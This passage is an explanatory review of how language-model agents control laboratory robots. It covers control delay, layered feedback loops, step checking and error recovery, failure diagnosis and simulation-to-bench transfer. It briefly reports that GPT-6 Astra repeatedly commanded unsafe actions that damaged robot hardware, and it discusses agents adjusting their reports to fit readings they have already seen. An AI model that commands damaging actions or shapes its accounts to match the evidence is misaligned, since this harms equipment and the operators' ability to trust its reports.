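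Feedback also stops working when the camera can't see the fingertips, and the hand often covers both the fingertips and the object as the gripper descends. Hu and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot with nine objects, including bottle caps and bolts. One arm grasped, with a feedback loop correcting it 20 times a second, while the other could move the camera to where it had a clear view. With a fixed camera, 64% of grasps succeeded. The rate rose to 76% when the camera moved only after a severe obstruction, and to 94% when it also followed the action and chose between possible viewpoints. If the view was lost, the grasping arm waited an average of 1.8 seconds.

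Even the best version made no sideways corrections in the last 2 cm. Hu and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the gripper closed within 2 cm of the target, so their figures measure how well the gripper was guided more than how securely it gripped. The average error at closing was 6.6 mm, which is fine for a Petri dish but more than ten times the clearance around the tube in the earlier error budget.

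Some contacts can't be undone, like the squeeze that launched the pen lid. In these cases, feedback has to arrive early enough to correct the motion before it does damage. How early depends on how fast things are moving and how long the correction takes.

### Overshoot is speed times delay

A feedback loop's control rate is how many times per second it measures and corrects, expressed in hertz (Hz). In their July 2026 study, Berman and colleagues put the rate needed to control a legged robot in real time at about 83 Hz. Without extended reasoning, the language models they tested managed 0.2–0.4 Hz, or one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. This was 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while the models worked.

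A legged robot falls over during such a pause, but an arm bolted to a bench holds its position, so Berman and colleagues expect a much smaller gap between paused and real-time performance for a fixed arm. They name laboratory automation as a plausible use.

The fixed base helps only while nothing else is moving. Suppose a quantity *x* changes at a steady speed *v*, and a sensor measures it at time *t*. If the resulting command takes effect after a delay τ, then by that time

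*x*(*t* + τ) − *x*(*t*) = *v*τ.

The overshoot is speed times delay. An arm that needs distance to brake travels a further *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is its deceleration. The table gives the overshoot at three illustrative speeds, and its last column is for a model that responds at 0.4 Hz.

| Event | Speed | Overshoot at 10 ms | Overshoot at 100 ms | Overshoot at 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
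| Gripper moving towards a rack | 50 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 5 mm | 125 mm |
| Water leaving a beaker | 2 g/s | 0.02 g | 0.2 g | 5 g |
| Bottle sliding through the fingers | 20 mm/s | 0.2 mm | 2 mm | 50 mm |

If the gripper hits something stiff, the overshoot produces force. At a contact stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, a 10 ms delay produces 5 N and a 100 ms delay produces 50 N, which could break a lot of glassware. A beaker that slips from the fingers 10 cm above the bench lands 0.14 seconds later, before a language model could read the first image.

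Pouring leaves more options. To keep the overshoot under 1 g with a delay of 2.5 seconds, the robot could pour at less than 0.4 g/s, so that 20 g takes at least 50 seconds. It could also stop early to allow for the amount it expects to pour during the delay, as Xu and colleagues' agent did at Notre Dame. But this requires a predictable delay. If the model takes anywhere from 2.5 to 5 seconds to respond, the amount poured at 2 g/s can vary by 5 g.

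Delay can also make a servo loop unstable, because the loop keeps correcting an error that the arm has already removed. If the gain is λ and the correction at time *t* depends on the error at time *t* − τ, the arm starts to swing past the target when λτ exceeds about 0.37, and the swings grow when λτ exceeds π/2. At the gain of 0.5 per second that Hu and colleagues used, the arm would begin to overshoot at a delay of 0.74 seconds and would never settle at delays above 3.1 seconds. A model that answers every 2.5 to 5 seconds therefore couldn't take over their loop while the arm kept moving.

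The simplest solution is to stop the arm before taking each image. Nothing then changes while the model computes the next command, so the image is still correct when the command arrives. Models that send one pose at a time mostly work this way, and when the task is to pick up a stationary beaker, the delay only makes it slower.

### What the arm does while the model thinks

In real-world tests of AMP1, Bagherieh and colleagues found that a successful trial took 280 seconds on average, with 69 seconds of motion and 211 of reasoning. Pushing four cubes into a row with a spatula took ten minutes, of which nearly eight were reasoning. The two specialist robot networks in the comparison averaged 44 and 62 seconds when they succeeded, but they succeeded in only 45% and 28% of trials, compared with 96% for AMP1. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that their system isn't yet practical at this speed.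 They argue that speeding up a capable system is more promising than trying to improve the abilities of a fast one, which seems right for a laboratory, where a failed run can waste the sample.

Waiting for a slow model can also strain the hardware. Leet and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon's slow reasoning could leave the arms stretched out against gravity for long periods, and that occasionally an arm overheated and the trial ended early.

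A motor that holds a weight in place does no mechanical work, but it needs current, which heats its windings. The torque at a robot arm's shoulder is the weight times its horizontal distance from the joint, so holding 1 kg 0.4 m away requires 3.9 N·m. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat to the square of the current, so bringing the weight in to 0.2 m cuts the heat from that load to about a quarter. A harness could fold the arm into a resting pose before each long model call. This would add a few seconds of movement, and an arm holding an open beaker has fewer safe resting poses.

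The chemistry doesn't wait either. If a hot plate warms a beaker by 4 °C per minute, 30 seconds of reasoning adds 2 °C.

Laboratories can pay more for a faster model or service tier. In Leet and colleagues' tests, the fastest configuration, GPT-6 Astra on an ultrafast service tier, completed subtasks nearly four times as fast as the cheapest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but cost about twelve times as much per subtask. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves rather than the service tier. Even the fastest configuration is far too slow to catch a slipping bottle.

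### Fast loops below and the model on top

The usual remedy is to divide the work by speed. The intervals below are typical rather than fixed.

| Layer | Time between corrections | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Motor controllers and force limits | About 1 ms | Holding joint angles, stopping after a collision |
| Local scripts and trained robot networks | About 10 to 500 ms | Visual servoing, pouring to a weight, closing on an object |
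| Language model | Seconds to minutes | Choosing steps, diagnosing failures, rewriting scripts |

The lowest layer of feedback does not involve the model. The Franka arm in Bagherieh and colleagues' tests has a collision reflex that interrupts its motion when the estimated external force or torque exceeds a threshold. The arm then will not execute further motion commands until the error is cleared. AMP1 could query the arm's state, request recovery and plan a different motion. The competing networks had no such recovery, and their trials ended when the reflex triggered, so part of AMP1's lead may come from the recovery feature in its harness.

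A force limit protects the arm and sturdy equipment better than it protects light labware. Pushing a 15 g tube across a bench with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 0.04 N, less than a typical wrist sensor can detect, so the tube can tip without triggering the limit. A force limit also doesn't make every command safe for the robot. Leet and colleagues describe another team's tests of GPT-6 Astra on real arms, which the team stopped after 33 recorded trials because the model had repeatedly commanded unsafe actions and damaged the hardware.

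In the middle layer, the model can write a program that makes the corrections, and that program runs at the robot's speed however slowly the model wrote it. Berman and colleagues asked models to balance a simulated four-legged robot by writing a controller in Python. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote controllers that kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly strong controllers, although those two models did far worse when they commanded the motors directly.

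The middle layer can also be a VLA if it takes over in a situation it was trained for. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 moves a simulated gripper to a point 8 to 12 cm above an object. A network trained on the contact part of the task then grasps the object in short bursts, after which Claude checks the result. This system succeeded in 98.4% of episodes in randomised scenes, compared with 72.0% for an earlier system whose model usually handed over the whole task at the start. Giving the earlier system only the new network raised its success rate to 93.0%, and giving it only the new handover rules raised it to 86.0%.

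Fang and colleagues then retrained the network on the combined system's successful runs, including the language model's slow early work, so that the network could take over earlier. This reduced the number of language-model calls by about 40% and the time per episode by 37.5%, with no loss of success.

### From exploring a laser to a fixed script

Laser alignment is an example of this division of labour. Anthropic is testing the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for connecting AI agents to instruments, with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. In one test, Claude had to align a laser beam. It made an adjustment, checked a camera image to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effects of its adjustments. These steps resemble the nudges used to measure an image Jacobian. Claude then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with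 a single command, so the model no longer had to reason at each step.

QuEra, which builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers, used the same approach for a harder problem. Several layers of automatic feedback keep its lasers at the very precise frequencies they need. A large disturbance can push a laser further than the fine adjustments can correct and into a neighbouring mode, where it is stable and appears to be locked but is at the wrong frequency. To recover the laser, a coarse control has to be swept far enough to leave the wrong mode, then eased back until the laser settles into the right one. According to a QuEra press release (2026), four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script that handled only the failures they had thought to list.

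QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude developed a replacement by running experiments on a test laser, including overnight. The finished controller receives no information about what went wrong. It reads the instruments, classifies the disturbance, runs the matching recovery and reports success only if the laser is locked and an independent wavelength reading agrees. In 700 timed trials, 100 for each of seven kinds of disturbance, it recovered the laser 695 times, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. The five failures had a common cause in the test rig, and the controller didn't report success in any of them. It also recovered from all 43 spontaneous mode changes during the project.

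This controller is an ordinary program that people can inspect, and no language model runs while it works. It sits above a feedback loop that reacts within microseconds. The hardware interface enforces limits and emergency stops independently of the model.

The agent also tuned the fast loop itself, which has 12 interacting settings. It tried about 12,500 combinations and measured the full noise spectrum after each one. The residual frequency noise fell to a fifth of its previous level, and the laser held its lock for about 19 hours unattended. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses per hour, it would have lost lock about 30 times. This tuning still requires the model, but the model can be slow because the existing loop keeps the laser under control between adjustments.

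QuEra's success depended on instruments that measured nearly everything that mattered, settings that could be reversed, and an agent that could try thousands of times without using anything up. Few experiments with liquids and glassware meet all these conditions. The agent also needed supervision. QuEra's laser specialist stopped it more than once from pursuing an idea that looked right but wasn't. Anthropic reports that researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech similarly had to guide Claude to recognise that errors caused by foaming samples were physical problems, not software bugs.

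### Faster networks and less waiting

VLAs are much faster than general language models, but still too slow for many tasks. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026) put the control period for contact-heavy work at about 33 ms. The four networks they timed took 117 to 396 ms on a powerful graphics card and 304 to 2,603 ms on a computer small enough to fit inside a robot.

To keep up with the robot, these networks produce a chunk, a short series of future commands, at each run. The robot can stop after every chunk and wait for the next, or it can compute the next one while still moving. In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), a network takes four steps to compute a chunk of 12 commands. It starts from an image taken at step 5 and finishes at step 9, so the robot skips the first four commands of the new chunk. The command for step 9 is based on an image four steps old. *Same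 Path, Less Time* (2026) notes that skipping ahead is only approximately right if the old and new plans disagree about the skipped steps.

Jung and colleagues ran 43,200 simulated episodes to measure this trade-off. Overlapping computation with movement made the robot up to 3.9 times as fast, but in the worst case it lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points. A laboratory would probably want the overlap when the robot is moving an empty gripper across the bench, but not when it is inserting a tube.

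Faster computation removes only part of the delay. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured each stage on a real robot. An image was 50.5 ms old when it reached the computer, the model took 61.6 ms to run, and the arm took another 15.3 ms to respond. The total was about 127 ms, not counting network traffic and queues. They cut the model's time by nearly two-thirds, to 22.0 ms, but the total fell only to 88 ms. At 50 mm/s, this reduces the overshoot from 6.4 mm to 4.4 mm. They also ran inference, command transmission and the arm's own control at separate rates, so that a slow model doesn't hold up the motors.

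*Acting While Understanding* (2026) splits the network into a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part that plans new movements at every control step. The fast part uses the latest finished interpretation and the robot's current state. This suits a task such as following a tube that has started to roll, where the goal stays the same and only the tube's position changes.

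For systems like AMP1, Bagherieh and colleagues propose reusing code that the model has already written, running feedback loops locally and planning the next motion during the current one. Planning during motion could shorten AMP1's average trial from 280 seconds to 211 at most, because reasoning takes 211 seconds and motion only 69. The next plan also often depends on whether the last grasp held, which is unclear until the arm has lifted the object. Reusing code could save more time, because a routine that already works needs little new reasoning. The routine can also check the grip or the balance many times a second while it runs.

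## Checking each experimental step and diagnosing errors

Fast feedback can correct a motion while it happens, but a laboratory procedure consists of many motions. Each step starts from the state the previous one left, so the robot has to check whether a step worked before it begins the next. Even a small failure rate per step is enough to ruin most long runs.

### How errors compound

If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability

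*P* = *p*<sup>n</sup>.

If each step of a 20-step procedure succeeds 99% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds about 82% of the time, and this falls to 36% if each step succeeds 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues cite the 82% figure as a reason to check every step in LabApprentice, their system at Notre Dame.

Checking helps if the robot can repeat a step that failed. Let *d* be the probability that a check detects a failure and *r* the probability that one retry succeeds. Each step then succeeds with probability

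*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.95, this gives 0.993, and the 20-step procedure succeeds about 86% of the time. Checks and retries help as much as making the robot seven times less likely to fail at each step.

The calculation makes four assumptions that do not hold in laboratory work: steps fail independently, a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the robot can undo every failure, and a check never rejects a good step. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, using illustrative numbers.

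| Conditions, with 95% success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| No checks | 36% |
| Checks and retries as above | 86% |
| The robot can undo only half of the failures | 56% |
| Only 20% of retries succeed, because the cause persists | 43% |
| Checks reject 5% of good steps, and repeating a good step ruins it | 32% |

The robot can't undo some failures, such as a spilled sample. Other failures have a persistent cause, such as an outdated camera calibration that makes the arm miss in the same direction every time. A check that wrongly reports a failed pour is worse than no check, because the robot pours again and the beaker gets a double dose.

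Some failures also stay hidden until it is too late to retry. Recursion's *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision* describes robotic grippers that leave plates slightly out of line, so the liquid misses the wells. The machine doesn't detect the error, and the scientists discover it a week later, when the data show that 20–30% of the wells are unusable.

### Twenty and thirty-one steps on a real robot

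*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both single steps and complete procedures on a two-armed laboratory robot. After a person reviews a protocol's requirements, the system matches the protocol to a library of 25 skills, such as attaching a pipette tip or opening an incubator door. Some skills use a VLA, some replay a human demonstration adjusted to the objects' current positions, and some send commands directly to an instrument.

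With recovery switched off, each of the 25 skills succeeded in 84–100% of its 50 trials, and 17 never failed. Five skills accounted for 33 of the 39 failures: positioning a tube for recapping, tightening its cap, replacing a plate's lid, attaching a pipette tip and putting a tube back. Most of these involve fitting one object onto or into another, where small position errors matter most.

The robot then carried out two complete tasks, 50 times each. The first, adding liquid to a six-well plate and loading the plate into an incubator, took 20 steps. The second, fetching the plate and washing the wells, took 31. Without recovery, 54% of runs succeeded in the first task and 40% in the second. The simple formula predicts 53% and 37% from the skills' average success rate of 96.9%, so the assumption that steps fail independently seems to have been reasonable for this robot.

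BioAgent checks the required conditions before each step and the outcome after it, but recovering from errors was harder than this procedure implies. If a cap isn't tight but the tube is still seated correctly, the robot tightens it again. If the tube is askew in the capping machine, the robot repositions it first. If neither is possible, the run ends. A partly completed liquid transfer can also end the run, because repeating the motion might put too much liquid in the well.

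With recovery, 66% of runs succeeded in the first task and 58% in the second. The failure rate per step fell from about 3% to about 2%, so recovery rescued roughly a third of the failed steps in the first task and two-fifths in the second. If it had rescued 86%, as in the calculation above, about 91% and 87% of runs would have succeeded.

Fifty runs are too few for either gain to be conclusive, but a separate comparison with 40 runs per condition also showed gains. In the first task, 20 runs succeeded with no recovery, 22 with retries only and 26 when the robot could also restore the starting conditions. The second task had 14, 19 and 21 successes.

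In this comparison, 33 runs failed despite full recovery. Zhang and colleagues attribute 16 of these failures to alignment or contact, 9 to the state of the liquid, 4 to the transition between steps and 4 to timing. Four runs completed every step but failed the final checks, so passing each step's own check didn't guarantee a valid result.

People also had to teach the robot the skills, which took 360 minutes for the first task. Teaching took 114 minutes for the second task because the robot could reuse 17 of the 24 skills it needed without changes.

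### A claim before each reading

LabApprentice checks its steps with ordinary bench instruments. Xu and colleagues tested its Kinova arm and Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks: pouring water to a target mass, heating a beaker and reweighing it, splitting water between two dishes, calibrating two conductivity cells, and making and measuring an electrically conductive hydrogel. They didn't modify any instrument, and the agent wrote its own program for the potentiostat, which measures electrical properties.

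After each step, the agent records a claim about what happened and whether the step passed, failed or is uncertain. It reads the instrument that the task names for that step only after recording this claim, then logs the reading, the criterion and a verdict. After the heating task, for example, the balance shows whether the beaker lost more than 1 g while away from the pan, which would suggest a spill.

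It probably matters that the agent writes its claim before it sees the reading, because a model that has already seen the reading can adjust its account to fit. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the log shows the step at which the agent's understanding of the bench stopped being accurate. The agent can't change the instruments or the success criteria, and the operator labels each criterion after the run.

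Even pouring takes more than one instrument to check. The agent filled the dishes while they stood on the balance, which gives the same reading whether water is in a dish or beside it on the pan. The operator therefore also used camera images to check for spills.

### How the agent learned to stop pouring early

The splitting task called for 4.0 or 3.0 g of water in each dish, with a tolerance of 0.5 g. In each of the first three runs, at least one dish was outside that range. During the third run, the agent measured about 0.8 g of water arriving after the command to stop, so giving that command when the dish reached its target weight would overshoot the allowed range.

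The agent stored a rule to stop pouring 0.8 g before the target. In the fourth and fifth runs, it filled each dish in a single pour and all the masses were within tolerance. In the fifth run, the agent revised the margin to 1.2 g. The 0.4 g change would use up most of the tolerance, so a fixed margin may not stay accurate and the agent needs to keep measuring it.

The rule describes the measured overshoot that results from speed and delay. To derive it, the agent needed accurate readings from the balance and had to infer from them that the excess was systematic and could be subtracted from the next target.

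Each run starts a new session, and the agent's only memory of earlier ones is a "skill store" that it maintains. The store contains programs, written instructions, notes and bench positions. To test its value, Xu and colleagues repeated one version of each of the first four tasks with an empty store. They left out the hydrogel task because of the cost of its materials. The times below cover reasoning, programming and robot motion, but not heating or waiting for the operator.

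| Task | First run | Last run | Time saved | Repeated version, with the store | Same version, empty store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 21 min | 9 min | 59% | 10 min | 23 min |
| Heating | 25 min | 20 min | 22% | 20 min | 25 min |
| Splitting | 48 min | 22 min | 54% | 48 min, later 22 min | 79 min |
| Calibrating | 20 min | 15 min | 24% | 15 min | Stopped after 34 min |

At least 84% of the saving in each task came from less reasoning and programming. The arm sped up much less. In the pouring task, its motion took about three minutes in the first run and two and a half in the last, while the model's cost fell from $8.79 to $2.30.

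The empty-store runs used the same model, instruments and checks, but the splitting run met only one of its three criteria. The calibration run ended when the agent cracked a dish before measuring anything. A check after that step could have detected the crack but not repaired it. The agent evidently needed the lessons from earlier runs as well as accurate instruments.

Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, with one operator on one bench, and did all the empty-store runs after the others. The five-minute difference in heating could easily be ordinary variation. The agent had to record claims in every run, so the study also can't show how much the claims contributed.

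### The hydrogel and the dropped lid

The hydrogel task combined the other four tasks into a workflow of about four hours. The agent added the conductive polymer PEDOT:PSS to a prepared solution, stirred the mixture, poured it into two dishes used as moulds, heated them for two hours and measured the gels. It used 13 of the 14 programs it had stored by then. It added 15.72 g of polymer (target 16.0 ± 0.5 g) and poured 5.26 g and 5.62 g into the moulds (target 6.0 ± 1.0 g each).

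One of the moulds lost its lid on the way. The agent treated the lid as held, but the mould was uncovered and camera images showed the lid on the bench. The agent picked it up again and confirmed the grip with a short test lift before carrying it. It then placed the other lid the same way on the first attempt. Without the images, one gel would have sat uncovered on the hot plate for two hours.

Both gels set, with conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 S/m, within the range published for similar gels. A gel the researchers made by hand from the same recipe measured 0.71 S/m. The agent's second gel was 58% more conductive than its first, although both came from the same mixture. The run still met all eight success criteria, because the relevant one required the agent to report this difference but set no limit on it.

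Part of the difference in conductivity between the gels may come from calibration. The program computes conductivity as κ = *K*/*R*, where *R* is the measured resistance and *K* is a constant that depends on the shape of the mould and how full it is. The resistances were 142.3 and 115.8 Ω, which differ by only 23%. The results imply constants of about 1.01 and 1.30 per centimetre, and the difference between these constants accounts for slightly more than half of the gap in conductivity. An error in either constant would look the same as a real difference between the gels.

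### What the operator did

The operator received 42 requests for help in the 18 runs, although seven runs had none.

| Reason for the request | Number | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting or moving a potentiostat cable | 16 | Four in each completed calibration run and four in the hydrogel run |
| Checking the bench or a measurement | 11 | Seven in the empty-store runs, three in calibration, one in the hydrogel run |
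| Wiping up, pouring back or refilling | 8 | Six in splitting, one in pouring, one in calibration |
| Permission for a step outside the instructions | 3 | Two in splitting, one in the hydrogel run |
| Clearing a stop or fault | 3 | Two in the empty-store calibration run, one in heating |
| Placing a vessel | 1 | Splitting |

Xu and colleagues count interventions separately, defining them as work by the operator beyond answering a request. The only one was in the second heating run. The cable changes were planned and did not count as interventions, because the task assigned them to the operator.

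The clean-ups are more revealing because they let the robot recover from failures it couldn't undo itself. For example, the agent overshot twice when filling a dish and got it right only after the operator emptied it. The first two splitting runs each had three requests for help, and the fifth needed none.

The counts leave out some human work. The operator stopped the calibration run after the dish cracked. Between runs, the researchers also corrected the agent's notes, its records of bench positions, two program descriptions and one set of written instructions. They changed no programs, but these corrections may account for some of the time saved.

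### From detecting an error to diagnosing it

Diagnosing an error means finding its cause, which can take more measurements than detecting it. Suppose a dish contains 1 g less water than expected. The dish's weight alone doesn't show whether the agent poured too little or spilled some, so the agent also has to weigh the beaker. If the beaker lost only as much as the dish gained, the pour was too short and the agent can add more. If the beaker lost 1 g more than the dish gained, the missing water is somewhere on the bench, and adding more to the dish won't remove it.

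Training a model to diagnose failures also costs more than training it to detect them, because written explanations are expensive to collect, while success-or-failure labels are easy to collect in bulk. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, train a model to do both, using many recordings labelled only as success or failure and a small number with written explanations.

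The easiest errors to handle are those that a check catches before anything moves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults in an automated setup that used the Model Hardware Standard: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the early trials by the technology company noze. Software can test for a specific sign of each fault, so the agent hardly needs to diagnose anything.

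A check of this kind can't fix a bad plan. Xu and colleagues cite a stress test by Guo, Sun and colleagues in an automated chemistry laboratory, where experts judged that only 24.9% of the 607 protocols sent by language-model agents were executable. That counts against the weaker bottleneck claim, that most failed runs had a correct list of steps. These agents called automated workstations instead of controlling an arm, so the result may not apply to simple tasks on an ordinary bench.

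### Foam in the protein samples

Genentech had Claude automate the BCA assay, a routine measurement of protein concentration that uses a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds. According to noze, it settled on about 140 µL per second for water and 10 µL per second for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common test protein. Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect the liquid.

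Bubbles in a protein solution change the volume drawn into the tip, interfere with the sensors that find the liquid's surface and distort the final optical reading. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude mistook the resulting errors for software failures. It first retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and produced more foam.

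The researchers told Claude that bubbles were causing the errors and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a set of reusable instructions. The machine had reported an error each time, but the retries had failed because they treated the wrong cause, and each one left the sample in a worse state. The compounding formula does not account for wrong diagnoses or for retries that make the sample worse.

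The sensors were arguably to blame, because an error code doesn't indicate foam and the bubbles had disturbed the instruments that Claude relied on. In another trial that noze describes, at the company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. The system then proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge, which is a sensible remedy.

The case for blaming Claude's physical understanding seems stronger. Handling viscous liquids slowly is standard advice, included in the pipetting tips from Promega, a laboratory reagent supplier. Claude itself had chosen a speed 14 times lower for the protein than for water. Once it had the explanation, it could continue without a new sensor.

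It could also have tested the two explanations with the liquids it already had. Suppose it considered a software fault and bubbles equally likely, and repeated the same commands with water. A software fault would probably cause the error again, say 90% of the time, while bubbles would do so only 5% of the time. If no error appeared, the probability of bubbles would rise to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%.

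A camera above the wells might have made this experiment unnecessary. But the researchers told Claude the cause and the remedy, so the episode doesn't show whether Claude would have found the remedy if it had known only about the bubbles. Anthropic presents this as an example of the limits of Claude's spatial and physical reasoning, which it attributes to learning about the physical world through text and images.

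Claude has done better when the evidence points more directly to the cause. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, the agent measured how a sample responded to different concentrations, and the readings at the top of the range were saturated. It discarded the plate and repeated the experiment with half the maximum concentration, without human help. Automata (2026), which makes laboratory automation software, describes a demonstration in which its platform detected labware in the wrong slot and Claude worked out how to recover. By contrast, noze reports that Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the laser hardware at QuEra. These are companies' accounts of a few selected cases, but they suggest that a vague error code with a physical cause is especially hard for current models to diagnose.

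### Explaining a failure from pictures

In LabRobFail, Wang and colleagues measured diagnosis separately from detection. They created faults in simulation by disturbing the arm's target positions, changing properties such as friction, mass and viscosity, skipping or reversing steps, or substituting the wrong object. The more than 20,000 recordings cover 11 types of failure and also include successful runs. Models answered questions about a grid of numbered pictures from each recording.

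The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.4 and for the small model that Wang and colleagues trained on such recordings.

| Question | GPT-5.4, familiar scenes | Trained model, familiar scenes | Trained model, new objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions did the robot perform? | 45% | 94% | 89% |
| Did anything go wrong? | 52% | 91% | 71% |
| In which picture did it go wrong? | 16% | 77% | 41% |
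| How severe is the failure? | 47% | 83% | 46% |
| What type of failure is it? | 39% | 73% | 49% |

"Familiar" means that the scenes resembled those used to train the small model. GPT-5.4 had no such training. It scored 16% on finding the moment of failure, which is a serious weakness because that information is needed to choose which step the robot should repeat. No other general model in the test scored higher on this question.

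The trained model's accuracy fell more for diagnosing errors than for detecting them when the objects and scenes were new. If a laboratory bought new glassware, the model's alarms could therefore still be fairly useful, but its explanations could be wrong about half the time.

Part of the gap between the two models comes from the trained model's familiarity with the test. It had seen thousands of questions in the same format and had learned how Wang and colleagues distinguished, for example, a "recoverable" failure from a "critical" one. Wang and colleagues also asked the models for a written correction and scored it by how closely its wording matched a reference answer, which penalises a good correction phrased differently.

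GPT-5.4 had also written the reference answers, using the simulator's records of each fault, whereas in the test it had only the pictures. Its reference answers don't prove that it can diagnose failures when it has good data, since the records already contained the answer. But a real bench offers more evidence than these pictures did. If a pour misses the beaker, the balance underneath will show that the mass hasn't changed, even though the miss may be hard to see in a small image.

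## Transfer from simulation to the bench and between laboratories

The failures in LabRobFail all happened in simulation, where much of the training of laboratory robots also takes place. A simulated arm can drop a beaker without breaking real glassware, and a computer can run many copies of a scene at once. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a method developed in simulation runs on physical hardware. Moving a method to another laboratory can cause a similar loss, because the gripper, cameras, bench and lighting may all differ.

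### What simulators leave out

A physics simulator calculates motion from values that people supply, such as mass and friction. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) built RoboGenesis, a program that creates simulated laboratories and records training data in them. It takes each object's mass and friction from a catalogue, so a simulated flask doesn't become slippery when it gets wet.

Developers may also make simulated grasps firmer than real ones. To reduce slipping, *Pipette* sets the stiffness of the gripper's fingers to 10,000 (normally in newtons per metre for sliding fingers). When such fingers close on a 50 mm beaker, each stops 25 mm short of its target and presses with 10,000 × 0.025 = 250 N. The full beaker in the earlier friction example needed only 1.6 N, and a real one would probably break at 250 N. The simulated beaker neither slips nor breaks, so a network trained on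 it can't learn how hard to squeeze.

RoboGenesis treats the objects a robot handles as rigid bodies, so a plastic cup can't buckle and a rubber seal can't compress. Some simulated moving parts are also simpler than real ones. In *Pipette*, the centrifuge lid swings open over two seconds once the gripper enters a zone around a virtual button, with no latch or spring to resist.

A simulator may draw a liquid without modelling how it flows. RoboGenesis puts a coloured shape in each vessel and moves it to the target vessel if the pour succeeds. Nothing splashes, drips or keeps flowing after the arm stops, so this simulation couldn't have revealed the 0.8 g that arrived late on the Notre Dame balance. Other simulators include more of the physics. *Labimus* (2026) models powders as particles and gives the robot readings from simulated instruments, and *DexBioLab* (2026) adds flames, vapour and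 bubbles that change what the cameras record.

Glass is hard to simulate accurately in both colour and depth images. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) says that perfectly copying complex materials and lighting is unfeasible, and that highlights and shadows, which are common with glassware, significantly affect vision-language-action models. A simulator normally calculates depth from the known geometry, so it gives the exact distance to an empty beaker, whereas a real depth camera may return the distance to the wall behind it. The simulator also leaves out sensor noise unless a developer adds it.

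Leet and colleagues tested real arms partly because simulation may miss sag, calibration drift and scatter in the arm's final position. These errors can be large. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a real pick-up run in which all 26 arm motions stalled or timed out before reaching the requested joint angles. The median error was 0.071 radians, or about 4°. An error of that size in the shoulder of an arm reaching 0.5 m would put the hand about 35 mm off target. The model detected the errors and adjusted, and the pick-up succeeded.

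A simulation that pauses while the model works leaves out the model's delay. In the same hardware tests, the model took a median of 25 seconds to answer each request, and these waits made up about 90% of the running time.

### Randomising, measuring and mixing

Domain randomisation trains a network on many versions of the simulation. Before each episode, software draws the settings ξ, such as the lighting and camera position, from a distribution *p*(ξ). Training then looks for the network π with the highest average success,

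E<sub>ξ∼p</sub>[*S*(π, ξ)],

where *S* is 1 if the network succeeds with those settings and 0 if it fails. If the real bench falls within the range of the draws, it is just one more variation. VLAs usually learn by imitation, so in practice developers use the draws to produce varied demonstrations.

Randomisation can't prepare a network for an effect that the simulator never varies. RoboGenesis varies the layout, clutter, cameras, objects, lighting and object positions, but none of these variations reproduces wet glass or a sagging arm. The LabVLA network succeeded almost as often in unfamiliar simulated scenes as in familiar ones (70.0% compared with 71.1%), and Ren and colleagues credit the randomisation. But the success rates of six of the eight networks in their comparison fell no further than that, without any training on RoboGenesis data.

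Varying the training data can also hurt performance. For each of 12 laboratory tasks, *Pipette* used 30 demonstrations recorded by a person steering the simulated arm. Software replayed them with dimmer light, faster motion, shifted cameras or small random errors in the joint angles, and kept only the replays that succeeded. The joint errors had a standard deviation of 0.005 radians, which moves a gripper 0.6 m from the joint by 3 mm. The table gives success rates before and after adding the replays to the training data, for two VLAs and for ACT, an imitation-learning network that isn't a VLA.

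| Tasks | ACT | SmolVLA | π<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tubes and dishes | 59.5% → 69.3% | 36.3% → 90.0% | 41.8% → 53.3% |
| Opening and closing lids | 79.3% → 83.5% | 63.0% → 83.5% | 65.8% → 68.0% |
| Placing and moving objects at instruments | 42.3% → 24.3% | 22.0% → 42.0% | 4.3% → 11.0% |

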